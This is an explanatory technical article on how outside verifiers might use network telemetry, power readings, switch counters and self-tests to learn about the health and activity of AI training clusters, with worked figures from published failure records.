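# Independent hardware-level evidence about the health and activity of AI training clusters

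## What a training cluster is and who can measure it

An AI training cluster is a large group of computers that work together on a single calculation, training an AI model. Chips called accelerators do the arithmetic. In most clusters these are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the largest clusters have tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Chips continuously log their power draw, switches count damaged packets, and power panels record how much electricity flows to each group of racks. Almost all of these readings stay with the operator, the company that runs the cluster and makes claims about its use. Independent hardware-level evidence is what a verifier, someone other than the operator, could learn from such instruments without relying on the operator's word.

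Rival states and domestic regulators both want this kind of evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND that has not been peer reviewed, argues that states may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot check that rivals do the same. It divides the checking into two tasks, confirming that operators describe their declared uses of a cluster accurately and confirming that there are no undeclared uses, whether in a known data centre or a hidden one. Instruments in a known data centre can help with all of this except ruling out use in a hidden one. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that domestic rules about training are hard to enforce without trustworthy reports of how companies use their computers. Some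 of the claims to be checked are quite narrow. For example, hardware readings might, in principle, support or contradict OpenAI's announcement in August 2026 that it had paused part of its training for two weeks.

### From the chip outwards

A typical server in such a cluster holds eight GPUs, according to Cisco (2025), a maker of network switches. The GPUs within a server exchange data over very fast, very short dedicated links; NVIDIA's version is called NVLink. The GPUs connected by these links form one fast domain. In the servers that *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes, each domain includes only one server, so any group of more than eight GPUs has to use the slower network between servers.

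Newer designs extend the fast domain to a whole rack. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) describes NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72, which has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs on 18 trays, with nine more trays of switches between them. Each GPU has up to 1.8 terabytes per second of bandwidth to the others. *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* (2025) reports larger domains, including switches announced for 2027 that connect 144 GPU packages and a Huawei design that joins up to 384 accelerators with optical links.

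Outside the fast domain, training traffic between servers travels over the compute fabric, a high-bandwidth network that engineers also call the back-end or east-west network. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta cluster with about 83,000 NVIDIA GB200 GPUs in a 150-megawatt site of five buildings. Each fast domain has 72 GPUs and spans two racks. Each GPU connects to the compute fabric at 800 gigabits per second (100 gigabytes per second), roughly a tenth of what the fast links provide. Network cards in the servers send the data, and three layers of switches (rack, fabric and spine) pass it on. Over longer distances, optical transceivers turn electrical signals into light and back again. The optical parts are delicate. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues, 2026) describes hundreds of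 thousands of fragile cables in the biggest installations, where dust from the building site can be enough to make a link drop in and out.

Servers also connect to other networks. The front-end network (or north-south network) links them to users, logging systems and the outside world; at Meta it provides 200 gigabits per second per GPU. A storage network brings in the training data and carries out checkpoints, which are saved copies of a partly trained model. A management network lets staff reach the switches and servers to repair them when the other networks fail. Some clusters combine these networks, and Cisco notes that some customers run storage over the front-end network. But training traffic usually has its own network. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) describes a cluster with two physically separate networks, one for the exchanges between accelerators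 and one for datasets, checkpoints and management, so that storage traffic cannot interfere with training. This separation also happens to help a verifier, because an instrument on the compute fabric can pick up the exchanges between accelerators with little else mixed in, and without touching users' requests on the front-end network.

How easy a link is to measure depends on its type. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on training traffic, explains that links inside a server are hard to inspect without special hardware, partly because their design is proprietary. Where the compute fabric runs on Ethernet, standard tools can often capture and read the packets. As the fast domain has grown from eight GPUs to 72 and beyond, traffic that once crossed an inspectable network now stays inside the rack.

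### One training step

Training repeats one short cycle many thousands of times. Avesani and colleagues work through a small example, a language model with about 128 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model) trained on eight GPUs. Each GPU holds a complete copy of the model and receives its own share of the text, 65,536 tokens (words or pieces of words).

In the forward pass, each GPU runs its text through the model, which predicts the next token at every position. In the backward pass, the GPU compares those predictions with the real text and calculates a gradient, which contains one number per parameter measuring how the error would change if that parameter changed. The text is too large to fit in memory at once, so each GPU processes it in two portions and adds up the gradients.

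At this point the eight GPUs hold eight different gradients, because each had different text. They need the sum. An operation in which many accelerators combine or share data is a collective operation, and the one that sums a set of numbers and returns the total to every participant is AllReduce. Each gradient here has 128 million values of two bytes, or 256 megabytes. In the common ring method, every GPU cuts its gradient into eight pieces and passes pieces to its neighbour, which adds its own values and passes them on, until each GPU holds one finished piece. The finished pieces then go round once more so that everyone has all of them. With *p* GPUs and a gradient of size *M*, each GPU sends

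2 × (*p* − 1)/*p* × *M*

which comes to 448 megabytes in this case. Adding GPUs barely changes the amount that each one sends, since the formula never exceeds 2*M*. Then comes the update: every GPU applies the same summed gradient to its copy of the model, the copies remain identical, and the next step begins.

By the same arithmetic, a model with 100 billion parameters has a gradient of 200 gigabytes, and neither the model nor the gradient fits on one chip along with everything else that training has to store. Operators therefore split large models as well as the text. Pipeline parallelism places successive layers of the model on different accelerators, which pass intermediate results from one to the next. Tensor parallelism divides the arithmetic within each layer, and in its basic form requires four AllReduce operations per layer in every pass forward through the layers and back. Because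 those operations are so frequent, engineers usually confine them to the fast domain. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attributes over 99% of the traffic volume to them in the GPT-type models it covers. Nearly all the bytes in such a job may therefore move within the fast domain, where outsiders have the most trouble observing traffic. The compute fabric carries the small remainder, which includes the gradient exchange, the traffic with the most recognisable timing.

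Accelerators send little between servers while they calculate. They finish almost together, then all transmit at once, as fast as the links allow. Khashab and colleagues describe bursts from many servers arriving at the same switch ports simultaneously. How often a gradient exchange occurs depends on the model, the amount of text per step and the hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates one every 6.2 seconds for a Llama model, while some other runs complete a cycle in about a second. Real systems send some of their data while still calculating, which reduces the contrast between quiet periods and bursts but doesn't remove it.

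The cluster's power draw follows the same rhythm, since a chip uses less power when it waits for data than when it calculates. According to *EasyRider* (2026), a large cluster's power draw may fall by 80 to 95% within a fraction of a second at the end of a step. A verifier can therefore look for the same pattern in two different physical places, the network and the power cable.

Synchronisation also means that a straggler, a device that runs slower than its peers, slows the entire job. An AllReduce cannot finish until every participant has contributed, and no accelerator can start the next step without the result. In a model split several ways, the delay spreads in stages: one slow GPU delays its layer, the layer delays its copy of the model, and that copy delays the gradient exchange for all the others. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (Lin, Jiang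 and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,079 training jobs at ByteDance, each on at least 128 GPUs, and simulated how long each job would have taken without stragglers. It estimated that 42.5% of the jobs ran at least 10% slower than they would have without them.

Inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests, lacks the cluster-wide rhythm of training because there are no gradients for the whole cluster to stop and exchange. Requests arrive whenever users send them, and they vary in length. Separate groups of accelerators serve separate requests, and the software adds and removes requests from each group's workload as it runs. A large model still occupies several accelerators, so data still moves within each group, sometimes a great deal of it.

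### Health and activity

Readings from a cluster can provide evidence about its health, meaning whether and how well the equipment is working, or about its activity, meaning what the equipment is being used for. A rising count of damaged packets on a fibre is evidence about health, whereas bursts of traffic every few seconds, in step with thousands of other fibres, indicate activity. Operators installed most of their instruments to monitor health, since faults cost them money, and get information about activity as a by-product.

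A measurement of a cluster can reflect its health, its activity, or both. If a verifier learns only that a job runs 15% below its expected speed, the cause may be the work rather than failing hardware. Lin and colleagues found that server faults were not a significant cause of the stragglers in their records. More often, the software had divided the layers unevenly, some accelerators had received longer texts than others, or a program had paused to clear its memory. A hardware fault can also look like a change in the work. A silent link may be broken, but it may also be idle or attached to accelerators that are busy with something that requires no exchange.

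### Three kinds of independence

The word "independent" is vague when applied to evidence because it doesn't specify who owns the instrument, who carries its data to the reader, or who interprets the result. The operator or another party can fill each role, in any combination. A verifier's own meter offers limited assurance if its readings travel unprotected through the operator's computers, and accurate data from a chip is of little use to someone who cannot interpret it.

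Power readings need interpretation. At Meta, Ardestani and colleagues found that the racks' power supplies consistently reported more power than the racks used. They knew this only because they had checked the supplies against an oscilloscope at the rack's input and separate sensors at the power panels. After some trials, they corrected the error by taking the 70th percentile of each minute's readings. Although no one had falsified the raw figures, an outsider relying on them would have overestimated the cluster's consumption. An outsider given the corrected figures would have had to trust the operator's correction.

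The operator is the least independent source, because it holds all three roles itself. A cloud provider that rents a cluster to an AI company is much more independent, since the claims to be checked are the customer's and the provider owns the switches. *LLMPrism* (2025) reports that providers of training platforms commonly record the time, size, source and destination of each network flow at the switch, and proposes reconstructing a job's timeline from these records. Such records can be independent of the customer in all three ways. They lose that independence when the provider trains its own models, and a provider may also be reluctant to report a customer that pays it billions.

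Equipment makers design the instruments and understand them best, but once they sell a device, the operator owns it and controls the network that carries its readings. Makers also have commercial interests. O'Gara and colleagues observe that chip companies might profit from monitoring, for example by stopping customers from training AI on cheaper gaming chips in breach of the terms of sale. An auditor who reviews logs supplied by the operator is independent only in how they interpret them, unless the contract also allows the auditor to bring instruments.

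A foreign government has the most demanding requirements. It will want independence in all three roles, and it may distrust the equipment maker as much as the operator, particularly if both come from a rival state. Baker and colleagues therefore give much of their attention to devices outside the chip, such as power sensors and network taps (devices that copy the traffic on a link without interrupting it) that both sides have examined. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) argues for the power meter because, when clamped around an input cable and secured against tampering, it requires no trust in the operator's hardware or staff. But a meter at the building's edge gives only one reading at a time for everything behind it, whereas the chips' own counters, which the operator controls, measure each accelerator separately.

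### Fingerprints and signatures

Two cryptographic tools can partly make up for a lack of independence. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always yields the same string, but changing a single digit in the file yields a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string. A party makes a hash commitment by handing over the string, which reveals nothing useful about the file but prevents the party from changing it unnoticed.

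Suppose an operator computes the hash of this week's power log and sends the verifier the resulting 64 characters. If a dispute arises three months later, the operator produces the log and the verifier runs the same function on it. If the strings match, the log has not changed since the operator sent the hash; if someone has changed 41 megawatts to 14, they will not match. When the data is easy to guess, such as a plain yes or no, the operator first mixes in a long random number, because otherwise the verifier could hash both answers and see which one matches. The commitment to the log does not show whether the figures were right when the operator wrote them down.

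Attestation is a signed statement by a device about its identity and the software it runs. The device signs with a secret key that the maker built into it, and anyone can use the matching public key to check signatures but not to forge them. Suppose a verifier wants to check that a network card runs approved software. The verifier sends the card a fresh random number. The card computes a hash of the software it loaded at start-up, signs the hash together with the random number, and returns both. The verifier checks the signature with the public key and compares the hash with the approved software's hash. The random number prevents an earlier reply from being reused. Passing these checks shows that a genuine card started with the right software, but not what traffic the card then carried. The result is also reliable only if the maker kept the keys safe and built the card honestly, so the signature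 is of little use to a government that distrusts the maker.

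## How switches and links measure and test themselves

In a network switch, the data plane is the hardware that receives a packet, looks up its destination and sends it out through the right port. The control plane is the software that fills in the lookup tables and reads the counters. Manufacturers used to fix the data plane's functions in the factory, and adding a new one could take years. *An Exhaustive Survey on P4 Programmable Data Plane Switches* (Kfoury, Crichigno and Bou-Harb, 2021) describes the move towards chips that the network's owner can program, mostly in a language called P4. The owner can program these switches to measure individual packets as they forward them and attach the results to them.

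Engineers call this in-band telemetry: switches write measurements into passing packets, or send reports about those packets, at every hop along the route.

### Telemetry inside the packet

The *In-band Network Telemetry (INT) Dataplane Specification* (2020), which the industry group P4.org wrote with contributions from Alibaba, Cisco, Intel and others, describes the usual method. Suppose a packet of gradient data travels between two servers through three switches.

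1. The first switch compares the packet with a list of traffic that the operator wants to watch. If it matches, the switch inserts a header with instructions, one bit for each type of reading, and adds its own readings.
2. The second switch finds the instructions and places its readings in front of the earlier ones. It also lowers a counter that limits how many devices may add data.
3. The last switch removes the header and all the readings, and can send them to the monitoring system along with its own. It forwards the original packet to the server, whose software needs no changes.

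The readings can include the switch's identity, the packet's entry and exit ports, its time in the switch and the length of the queue it joined. Suppose a packet spends 0.6, 14 and 0.7 microseconds in three successive switches, and the second reports a queue of 1.4 megabytes. A link that carries 100 gigabytes per second needs 14 microseconds to clear that queue, so the queue accounts for the delay. Timing the whole journey from a server would show that the packet was late, but not where or why.

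All this takes up space in the packet. Let each switch add four fields of four bytes: its identity, the two port numbers, the delay, and the queue's number and length. The specification also requires a 12-byte instruction header and, in its common formats, a 4-byte marker that gives the type and length of the telemetry. For three hops the total is

12 + 4 + 3 × (4 × 4) = 64 bytes

Sixty-four bytes of telemetry add 1.56% to a 4,096-byte packet. This packet size is realistic, since *Communication-Semantic-Aware RDMA Loss Recovery for QP-scalable Hyperscale AI Training* (2026) simulates training traffic with 4-kilobyte packets. Avesani and colleagues put the ordinary protocol overhead of such traffic at a few percent in favourable conditions, so telemetry would increase it noticeably. If the switches also recorded when the packet arrived and left, at eight bytes per timestamp, the total would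 rise to 112 bytes, or 2.7%. The relative overhead is much larger for small packets, and 64 bytes of telemetry would double the size of a 64-byte packet.

If the last switch strips the telemetry, the packet carries 32 extra bytes between the first and second switches and 48 between the second and third. The full 64 bytes cross a link only if a later device, such as the receiving server's network card, strips the telemetry instead.

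The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, has an equivalent. *Data Fields for In Situ Operations, Administration, and Maintenance (IOAM)* (Brockners, Bhandari and Mizrahi, 2022) defines an 8-byte trace header and 4-byte fields for the same four readings. The example needs 8 + 48 = 56 bytes, or 1.37%, not counting the header of whichever protocol carries the data.

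Either method can leave gaps. A device that does not support the IETF format forwards the packet without adding anything, but each supporting device can record the packet's hop limit, a number that normally falls by one at every router. If the recorded values drop from 63 to 61, one device in between added no data. The P4.org rules forbid switches from splitting a packet to make room for telemetry. If a switch's readings would make the packet too long for the next link, the switch can leave them out and set a flag, but the flag does not identify which switch left them out.

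### Separate reports from each switch

In another variant, often called postcards, every switch sends its readings straight to the monitoring system and adds nothing to the packet. The monitoring system then receives three reports for each packet instead of one, and has to work out which reports belong to the same packet. The P4.org specification also allows a compromise in which the packet carries only the instructions and each switch reports separately. In the worked example, this adds 16 bytes (0.39%) to each packet, however many switches it passes through.

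The choice matters when packets are lost, because readings stored in a packet lost at the second switch never reach the third, while a postcard from the first switch has already been sent. *Telemetry Report Format* (2020), a companion specification, also lists packet drops and queue congestion among the events that can trigger a report, so the switch that discards a packet can report the loss.

Operators are unlikely to collect readings for every packet. An 800-gigabit link at full speed carries about 24 million 4,096-byte packets per second. At 48 bytes of readings per packet, that link would produce 1.2 gigabytes of telemetry every second. Sampling one packet in a thousand cuts this to 1.2 megabytes per second. That sample is enough to find a persistent queue but could miss a brief fault that affects only a few packets. Both standards let the operator choose which traffic to watch.

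An outsider sees only the telemetry that the operator chooses to share, if any. The *In-band Network Telemetry (INT) Dataplane Specification* assumes that all participating devices belong to one administration. It treats the devices that insert, add and remove telemetry as trusted, and tells operators to strip the data at the network's edge so that none leaks out. It also lets equipment makers decide exactly what several readings mean, including the unit of the timestamps and the definition of delay. A verifier would need the reports, the maker's definitions and a way to detect altered readings.

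### Why slow polling hides bursts

In-band telemetry follows chosen packets, but most monitoring relies on counters, which are simpler. A port keeps a running total of the bytes it has sent. Monitoring software reads the total at intervals and divides the increase by the time elapsed to get the average rate. The total includes every byte, but it doesn't show when within an interval the bytes were sent.

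If a training job on an 800-gigabit link repeatedly transmits at full speed for 200 milliseconds and then stays silent for 800, readings two seconds apart give an average of 160 gigabits per second. A steady flow at that rate gives the same readings but lacks the on-off pattern that would suggest training.

Recovering a regular rhythm takes more than two readings per cycle. Readings every two seconds might therefore reveal the 6.2-second cycle estimated for a Llama model, but not the one-second cycle of a faster run. They may even produce a false, slower rhythm, just as film can make a fast wheel seem to turn slowly.

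Working systems often take readings no more frequently than this. Juniper's *Telemetry and Monitoring*, the switch maker's guide to its design for AI clusters, shows equipment that reports traffic and queue readings every two or five seconds and whether a port is up every 120 seconds. *From ASIC to Fleet* (2026) describes a large cloud operator's system that reads its network cards only every five minutes, which is too infrequent to find a training cycle. The interval is adequate for the system's purpose, which is to combine these readings with counts of errors and discarded packets from the attached switch so that engineers can tell whether packets went missing in the card or in the network.

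*SAKURAONE* (2026), a study of a cluster used to develop language models, used switch readings taken every 60 seconds and warns that they smooth out bursts shorter than a second. The study also could not assign switch traffic to individual jobs. Faster readings alone would not have fixed this, because one job used two sections of the cluster but counters were available for only one, and another job shared its section with a separate six-server job that inflated the totals.

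Very short bursts can almost disappear from an average traffic rate. In an experiment in *High-Speed Generation of Periodic Traffic Patterns on P4TG* (2026), a programmable switch sent bursts at 294 gigabits per second towards a server that was also receiving an ordinary data transfer over a 100-gigabit link. The bursts overloaded the server, and the transfer fell below 8 gigabits per second. The bursts lasted only microseconds and averaged 0.1 gigabits per second, or 0.03% of their peak rate. A large gradient exchange lasts far longer and raises the average much more, so the experiment is better evidence that averages can miss faults than that they can miss training runs.

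Some switches partly solve the problem with a high-water mark, a register that holds the largest value since the last reading. Juniper's guide recommends collecting the peak occupancy of each queue, and *From ASIC to Fleet* includes similar readings. A high-water mark shows that at least one burst filled the queue to the recorded level, but not when or how many times this happened.

### Faster samples and histograms

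Khashab and colleagues, who work mostly at NVIDIA, use the term high-frequency telemetry for samples taken every 100 microseconds to 10 milliseconds. An 800-gigabit link can carry up to 200 gigabytes between readings taken two seconds apart, but at most 10 megabytes between readings taken 100 microseconds apart. High-frequency samples would show the gradient exchanges in the earlier example as clear blocks 200 milliseconds long, with smaller dips inside each block.

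The team describes using such samples when it first brought up a cluster. Training performance dropped from time to time, and the plots showed brief, sharp falls in network traffic during collective operations. The cause was a background program using up the servers' resources. After removing it, the engineers noticed that the network cards still did not reach full speed, and found an error in the settings passed to the communication software. In both cases, network measurements revealed a problem in the servers' software. An operator can inspect the servers to find such a problem, but an outsider with only the network samples would have seen the dips without being able to explain them.

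Even 100 microseconds is longer than some messages take to send. Khashab and colleagues explain that collective operations split large transfers into messages of a few megabytes, which take tens of microseconds each. Their switches therefore also build histograms at microsecond resolution. The hardware measures the traffic in each microsecond, adds one to the count for that level of traffic and discards the individual measurement.

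For the link that transmits for 200 milliseconds and rests for 800, a histogram of one second would have 200,000 microseconds in the full-speed bin and 800,000 in the idle bin. For a steady flow at a fifth of full speed, with evenly spaced packets, almost all of the million microseconds would fall near the 20% mark. The histogram thus uses only a handful of numbers to distinguish two cases that slow polling cannot. But it does not record the order of events, so one long burst and thousands of tiny ones can produce the same histogram. Recovering the length of a training step therefore still requires samples in sequence.

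Those samples produce a lot of data. Reading one 8-byte counter every 100 microseconds generates 80 kilobytes per second. Doing this at one end of one link for each of the 83,000 GPUs in the Meta cluster described earlier would generate 6.6 gigabytes per second. A verifier interested in step timing could sample every 10 milliseconds instead, which would give about a hundred points per one-second cycle and reduce the total to 66 megabytes per second.

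### Light, heat and corrected errors

A typical optical transceiver measures its temperature, the current through its laser, and the power of the light it sends and of the light it receives. Switches read these values over a management connection.

The readings are most useful in combination. Suppose a laser sends one milliwatt and the module at the other end normally receives half a milliwatt. If the received power falls to a tenth of a milliwatt while the transmitted power stays the same, the likely cause is between the two modules, such as dust on a connector or a sharply bent fibre. A laser that needs more and more current to produce the same light is probably ageing. A high temperature may point to blocked airflow or a failing module. The usual industry specifications allow power readings to be wrong by three decibels (a factor of about two) in either direction, so a change over time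 is often more informative than the value itself.

Optical power is a very poor indicator of activity. Ethernet links normally transmit continuously, filling the gaps between packets with meaningless data, so the received light is about as strong on an idle link as on a busy one. A normal reading shows only that a working transmitter is attached to the other end of the fibre.

Error counts are a more sensitive measure of a link's condition. At current speeds, receivers misread some bits even on good links, so the sender adds redundant data that lets the receiver correct small errors. In the code commonly used for these links, each block has 544 ten-bit symbols, 30 of them redundant, and the receiver can correct up to 15 wrong symbols. If a block contains more, the correction fails and the network loses data. At 800 gigabits per second, a receiver that misreads one bit in 100 million would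 correct about 8,000 errors per second, with no visible effect on the servers.

A rising count of corrected errors can therefore warn of trouble before any packet is lost. How the errors are distributed across blocks also matters. If two links each correct 10,000 symbols per second, but one never needs more than two repairs in a block while the other sometimes needs 14, only the second is close to losing data. Histograms of repairs per block show this difference. The receiver also decodes the filler data, so these counts, like the optical readings, continue when the link has no packets to carry.

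NVIDIA describes using error counts to diagnose a network problem on one of its own supercomputers. A long-running language-model job was supposed to use the full bandwidth, but its traffic dropped sharply at irregular intervals. The network cards were resending many packets, and switch counters showed that the errors came from a single port on a spine switch. When engineers disabled that port, the bandwidth recovered. NVIDIA is promoting its monitoring products here, but the recovery is good evidence that the port was at fault.

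Even a switch with the necessary hardware may not report the error rate before correction. In the software release that Juniper's guide covers, one Juniper switch cannot export it. A verifier planning to rely on this measurement would have to check support for each model and software version.

### What a self-test can establish

"Self-testing switch" is not a well-defined product category, but recent switch chips include some features for measuring and testing links. For example, Cisco lists in-band telemetry, counters for very short bursts, measurements of physical link quality, and detection of deteriorating links from histograms for its 102.4-terabit Silicon One G300. The list includes no figures on how many faults these features catch.

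Cisco also describes the chip as ready for Ultra Ethernet, a set of network standards for AI and scientific computing that an industry consortium first published in June 2025. An optional part of the standards lets neighbouring devices resend damaged packets across a single link. Servers may then detect no packet loss on a poor link, which makes the link's own error counters more important.

A self-test uses data whose correct result is known in advance, so a failure is much easier to recognise than with telemetry, which measures whatever traffic is present. Several older self-test techniques each cover a different part of the system.

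The simplest is to send a known pattern of bits over a link. The transmitter produces a long sequence that looks random but follows a short formula, and the receiver generates the same sequence and counts the differences. No normal traffic can use the link, or at least the part of it under test, in the meantime. If *n* bits arrive without an error, and errors occur independently, the tester can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below

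3/*n*

At 800 gigabits per second, a test can support a claim of fewer than one error per trillion bits in less than four seconds, but a claim of fewer than one per thousand trillion takes more than an hour. Links that rely on error correction will usually show some raw errors, so the tester compares the measured rate with the rate that the error-correcting code can handle. A pass shows that the transmitter, cable and receiver carried bits well enough during the test. The test does not check whether either switch forwards packets correctly, and if the room is cool at the time, it may miss a connector that fails only in the heat.

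A loopback test helps locate a fault by sending a signal back to its source from a chosen point, which can be inside the switch chip, in the transceiver or at the far end of the cable. If the test passes inside the chip but fails once it includes the local transceiver, the fault is probably in the transceiver or its connection to the chip. A pass clears only the part of the path inside the loop, so an internal loopback can pass with no cable plugged in.

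Chips can also test their own circuits. In a built-in memory test, a small circuit writes zeros and ones to every cell in a set order and reads them back, which reveals cells that are stuck or that change when a neighbour changes. A built-in logic test feeds many patterns through the chip's logic and compresses the outputs into a short number, which the chip compares with the number a working chip would produce. With a 32-bit number, a faulty output has roughly a one in four billion chance of matching by accident. These tests overwrite the memory and interrupt normal operation, so chips mostly run the full versions in the factory or at start-up. The tests find the kinds of physical defect that the test designers anticipated, so a chip can pass even if its design contains a mistake or its forwarding table is wrong.

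Probe packets test the network while it is running. The P4.org specification allows a device to create probes or copy real packets, mark them for removal at the end of the route and collect telemetry on the way. Khashab and colleagues describe network cards that connect to as many as four separate networks, called planes, and send probes on each to measure the round-trip time to a destination. When several probes in a row receive no reply, the card stops using that plane for that destination. In their test of a single failed link, traffic recovered in less than three milliseconds to 75% of its original rate, the most that the three remaining planes could carry.

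A returned probe shows only that one packet got through at one moment, and other packets may have taken different routes. If a network spreads packets at random over 64 equally good paths and one path is broken, it takes about 290 independent probes to have a 99% chance of hitting it. Brockners and colleagues add that network devices may treat probes differently from regular traffic, which is one reason to measure real packets instead. However, according to the P4.org specification, one way of marking packets for telemetry is likely to change the path they take.

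In automatic test packet generation, a program reads the forwarding tables of every switch, works out which groups of packets the network should treat alike, and selects a small set of test packets that together use every link or every forwarding rule. The pattern of failures then helps locate the fault. For example, one packet might cross links A and B, a second B and C, and a third A and C. If only the third arrives, link B is probably faulty.

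This method checks whether switches forward its test packets as their tables prescribe. It does not check whether the operator wrote the right tables, and a few test packets will not reproduce the queues that form when thousands of accelerators transmit together. It also works less well where switches choose routes based on current traffic. In Khashab and colleagues' network, each switch sends a packet to one of its least busy ports, so nobody can predict exactly which links a test packet will use.

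For a verifier, the bigger gap is that a program generating tests from the operator's tables will not send a packet over a link the tables omit. Test packets can still confirm that the listed links exist and work, which helps check a declared network plan.

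## What records from working clusters show about health

Large training clusters break constantly, so a verifier who finds faults in a record needs to know how many to expect. The best-known figures come from Meta's training of its largest Llama 3 model in 2024. Over 54 days, the job ran on 16,384 H100 GPUs and stopped unexpectedly 419 times, about once every three hours. Dividing the GPU time by the number of interruptions gives

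(16,384 × 54 × 24) / 419 ≈ 50,700 GPU-hours

per interruption. At this rate a single GPU would run for nearly six years between interruptions. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs gets through 4.8 million GPU-hours a day, so it would have about 95 interruptions daily, or one every 15 minutes.

A single job could not make progress under those conditions if engineers had to restart it by hand after every failure. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that stopping, diagnosing and resuming a failed job takes from several hours to days. Operators of very large clusters have to prevent most faults or write software that lets the job continue despite them.

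Other counts differ widely from Meta's. *Why Distributed Training Fails at Scale*, an article by the cloud company CoreWeave, cites research from Meta's AI laboratory in which the mean time to failure was 7.9 hours with 1,024 GPUs and 1.8 hours with 16,384. In *FLARE*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted 127 errors in three months of records from a cluster of more than 6,000 GPUs at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company.

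| Record | GPU-hours per failure | Failures per day with 200,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 run | 50,700 | 95 |
| CoreWeave, 1,024 GPUs | 8,100 | 590 |
| CoreWeave, 16,384 GPUs | 29,500 | 160 |
| Cui and colleagues, over 6,000 GPUs | about 100,000 | about 50 |

The last row assumes that every GPU was busy for the whole three months, and any idle time would lower the figure. CoreWeave's numbers are second-hand, and they don't fit a constant failure rate per GPU. At a constant rate, a job sixteen times larger would fail sixteen times as often, or every half hour instead of every 1.8 hours. A reader can use the table to spot an absurd record, such as a log with three faults in a month for 200,000 GPUs, but not to decide whether 60 faults a day is too few.

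Some of the spread comes from what each operator counts as a failure. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library*, describe VCCL, software that the company Infrawaves uses for collective operations on its clusters. In ten months of records from one cluster in 2025, link faults outnumbered GPU faults. Many were brief, and about half of the brief ones cleared within seconds. With NVIDIA's standard software, a longer link failure can hang or crash the whole job. VCCL waits about ten seconds and then resends the missing data through a second network card. After Infrawaves turned this feature on in a 24,000-GPU cluster in October 2025, the GPU time lost to link failures fell by nearly 90%, although the feature does not make links more reliable.

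Link faults can be far more frequent than job interruptions. Khashab and colleagues simulated a worst case taken from real clusters, in which a network for about 64,000 GPUs had ten brief link failures a minute. That would be 14,400 a day, though they saw such rates only a small fraction of the time. They also deliberately cut links during a training run on 64 servers, where a step normally took 2.95 seconds. Cutting a link between switches had a negligible effect on the step time, and cutting a server's own link lengthened it by less than 5%. Steady step times are therefore weak evidence that a cluster's network is healthy.

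Slowdowns are about as common as outright failures. The Ant Group records contain 135 slowdowns and 127 errors. *Holmes* (Yao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured training on tens of thousands of GPUs and found that some steps took more than twice the normal time. So if a step suddenly takes twice as long, the operator hasn't necessarily changed the workload.

Operators also disagree about the causes. Cui and colleagues attributed 78 of their 135 slowdowns to changes in software or settings, and the other 57 to sudden problems, mostly in hardware. *LLMPrism* cites an earlier study that attributed more than 81% of slowdowns to network congestion. *GREYHOUND*, by Wu, Wang and colleagues, examines a shared cluster of over 10,000 GPUs and lists competition for resources, deteriorating devices and congestion as causes. It covers only temporary slowdowns, so it would not include a job that runs slowly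 from start to finish because of a bad line of code.

### Finding a straggler from the switch

Khashab and colleagues report that they can find many stragglers by looking only at network ports, even when the network is not the cause. The method relies on accelerators waiting for one another during a collective operation.

Suppose four servers, A to D, pass gradients round a ring in messages of 4 megabytes, over links that carry 100 gigabytes per second. At full speed, a message takes 40 microseconds. Server C has a fault and can supply data at half that speed, so its messages take 80 microseconds. D cannot pass on a piece of the gradient until C has delivered it, so D sends for 40 microseconds and then waits for 40. The delay travels round the ring, and soon A and B are also alternating between sending at full speed and waiting.

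All four servers now send one message every 80 microseconds. An ordinary traffic counter shows 50 gigabytes per second on every port, so it can't be used to identify C as the cause, but the microsecond histograms described earlier can. At A, B and D, about half of the microseconds are full and half are empty. A microsecond has room for about 24 packets of 4,096 bytes. C never receives data fast enough to fill its link, so it might send 8 packets in one microsecond and 15 in the next. Its readings spread across the middle of the histogram, where the healthy ports have almost none.

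This is promising for an outsider because the histograms come from the switch and require nothing from the server. The method locates the slow machine but doesn't explain why it is slow, which suits an operator who wants to remove the machine quickly and investigate later. If every server slows down equally, no port stands out. The paper shows an example histogram but doesn't report how many stragglers the method finds or how often it raises a false alarm. The engineers confirmed their diagnoses by comparing the network readings with step times and with the faults they eventually found, information that a verifier might lack.

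A second check also needs only switch data. Because NVIDIA's switches tend to send traffic through their least busy ports, all the links from one switch up to the next layer should carry nearly equal traffic. An uneven pattern suggests a misconfigured card, switch or communication library. The same comparison works across the network planes that each card connects to.

A verifier would have to know the network's design before using this check elsewhere. Conventional Ethernet usually sends a whole flow along one path, so several large flows can land on the same link by chance. When Khashab and colleagues tested conventional Ethernet, the typical pair of GPUs reached 300 gigabits per second but some pairs reached only 25, even though nothing was faulty.

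A slowdown caused by neighbouring jobs can also look like a fault. When NVIDIA trained a model on 16 servers while 16 others sent heavy traffic over a conventional network, the step time rose from 735 milliseconds to 1.18 seconds. On NVIDIA's own network design, it rose from 667 to 668 milliseconds. The size of the difference deserves some caution because NVIDIA chose and ran the comparison, but congestion between neighbouring jobs is a familiar problem on shared networks.

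### Readings from inside the servers

Engineers usually need data from the server behind a slow port to explain why it is slow. VCCL runs on that server as part of the training job. It records when it hands each message to the network card and when the card signals that the message has arrived. VCCL calculates the speed over a sliding window of several messages because any one message may have queued behind another.

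It reports a network fault only when the speed falls to less than half the recent average for the same kind of operation and the data waiting in the card exceeds twice its previous maximum. The second condition distinguishes a slow network, which makes data pile up in the card, from a slow GPU, which also lowers the speed but leaves the card with little to send.

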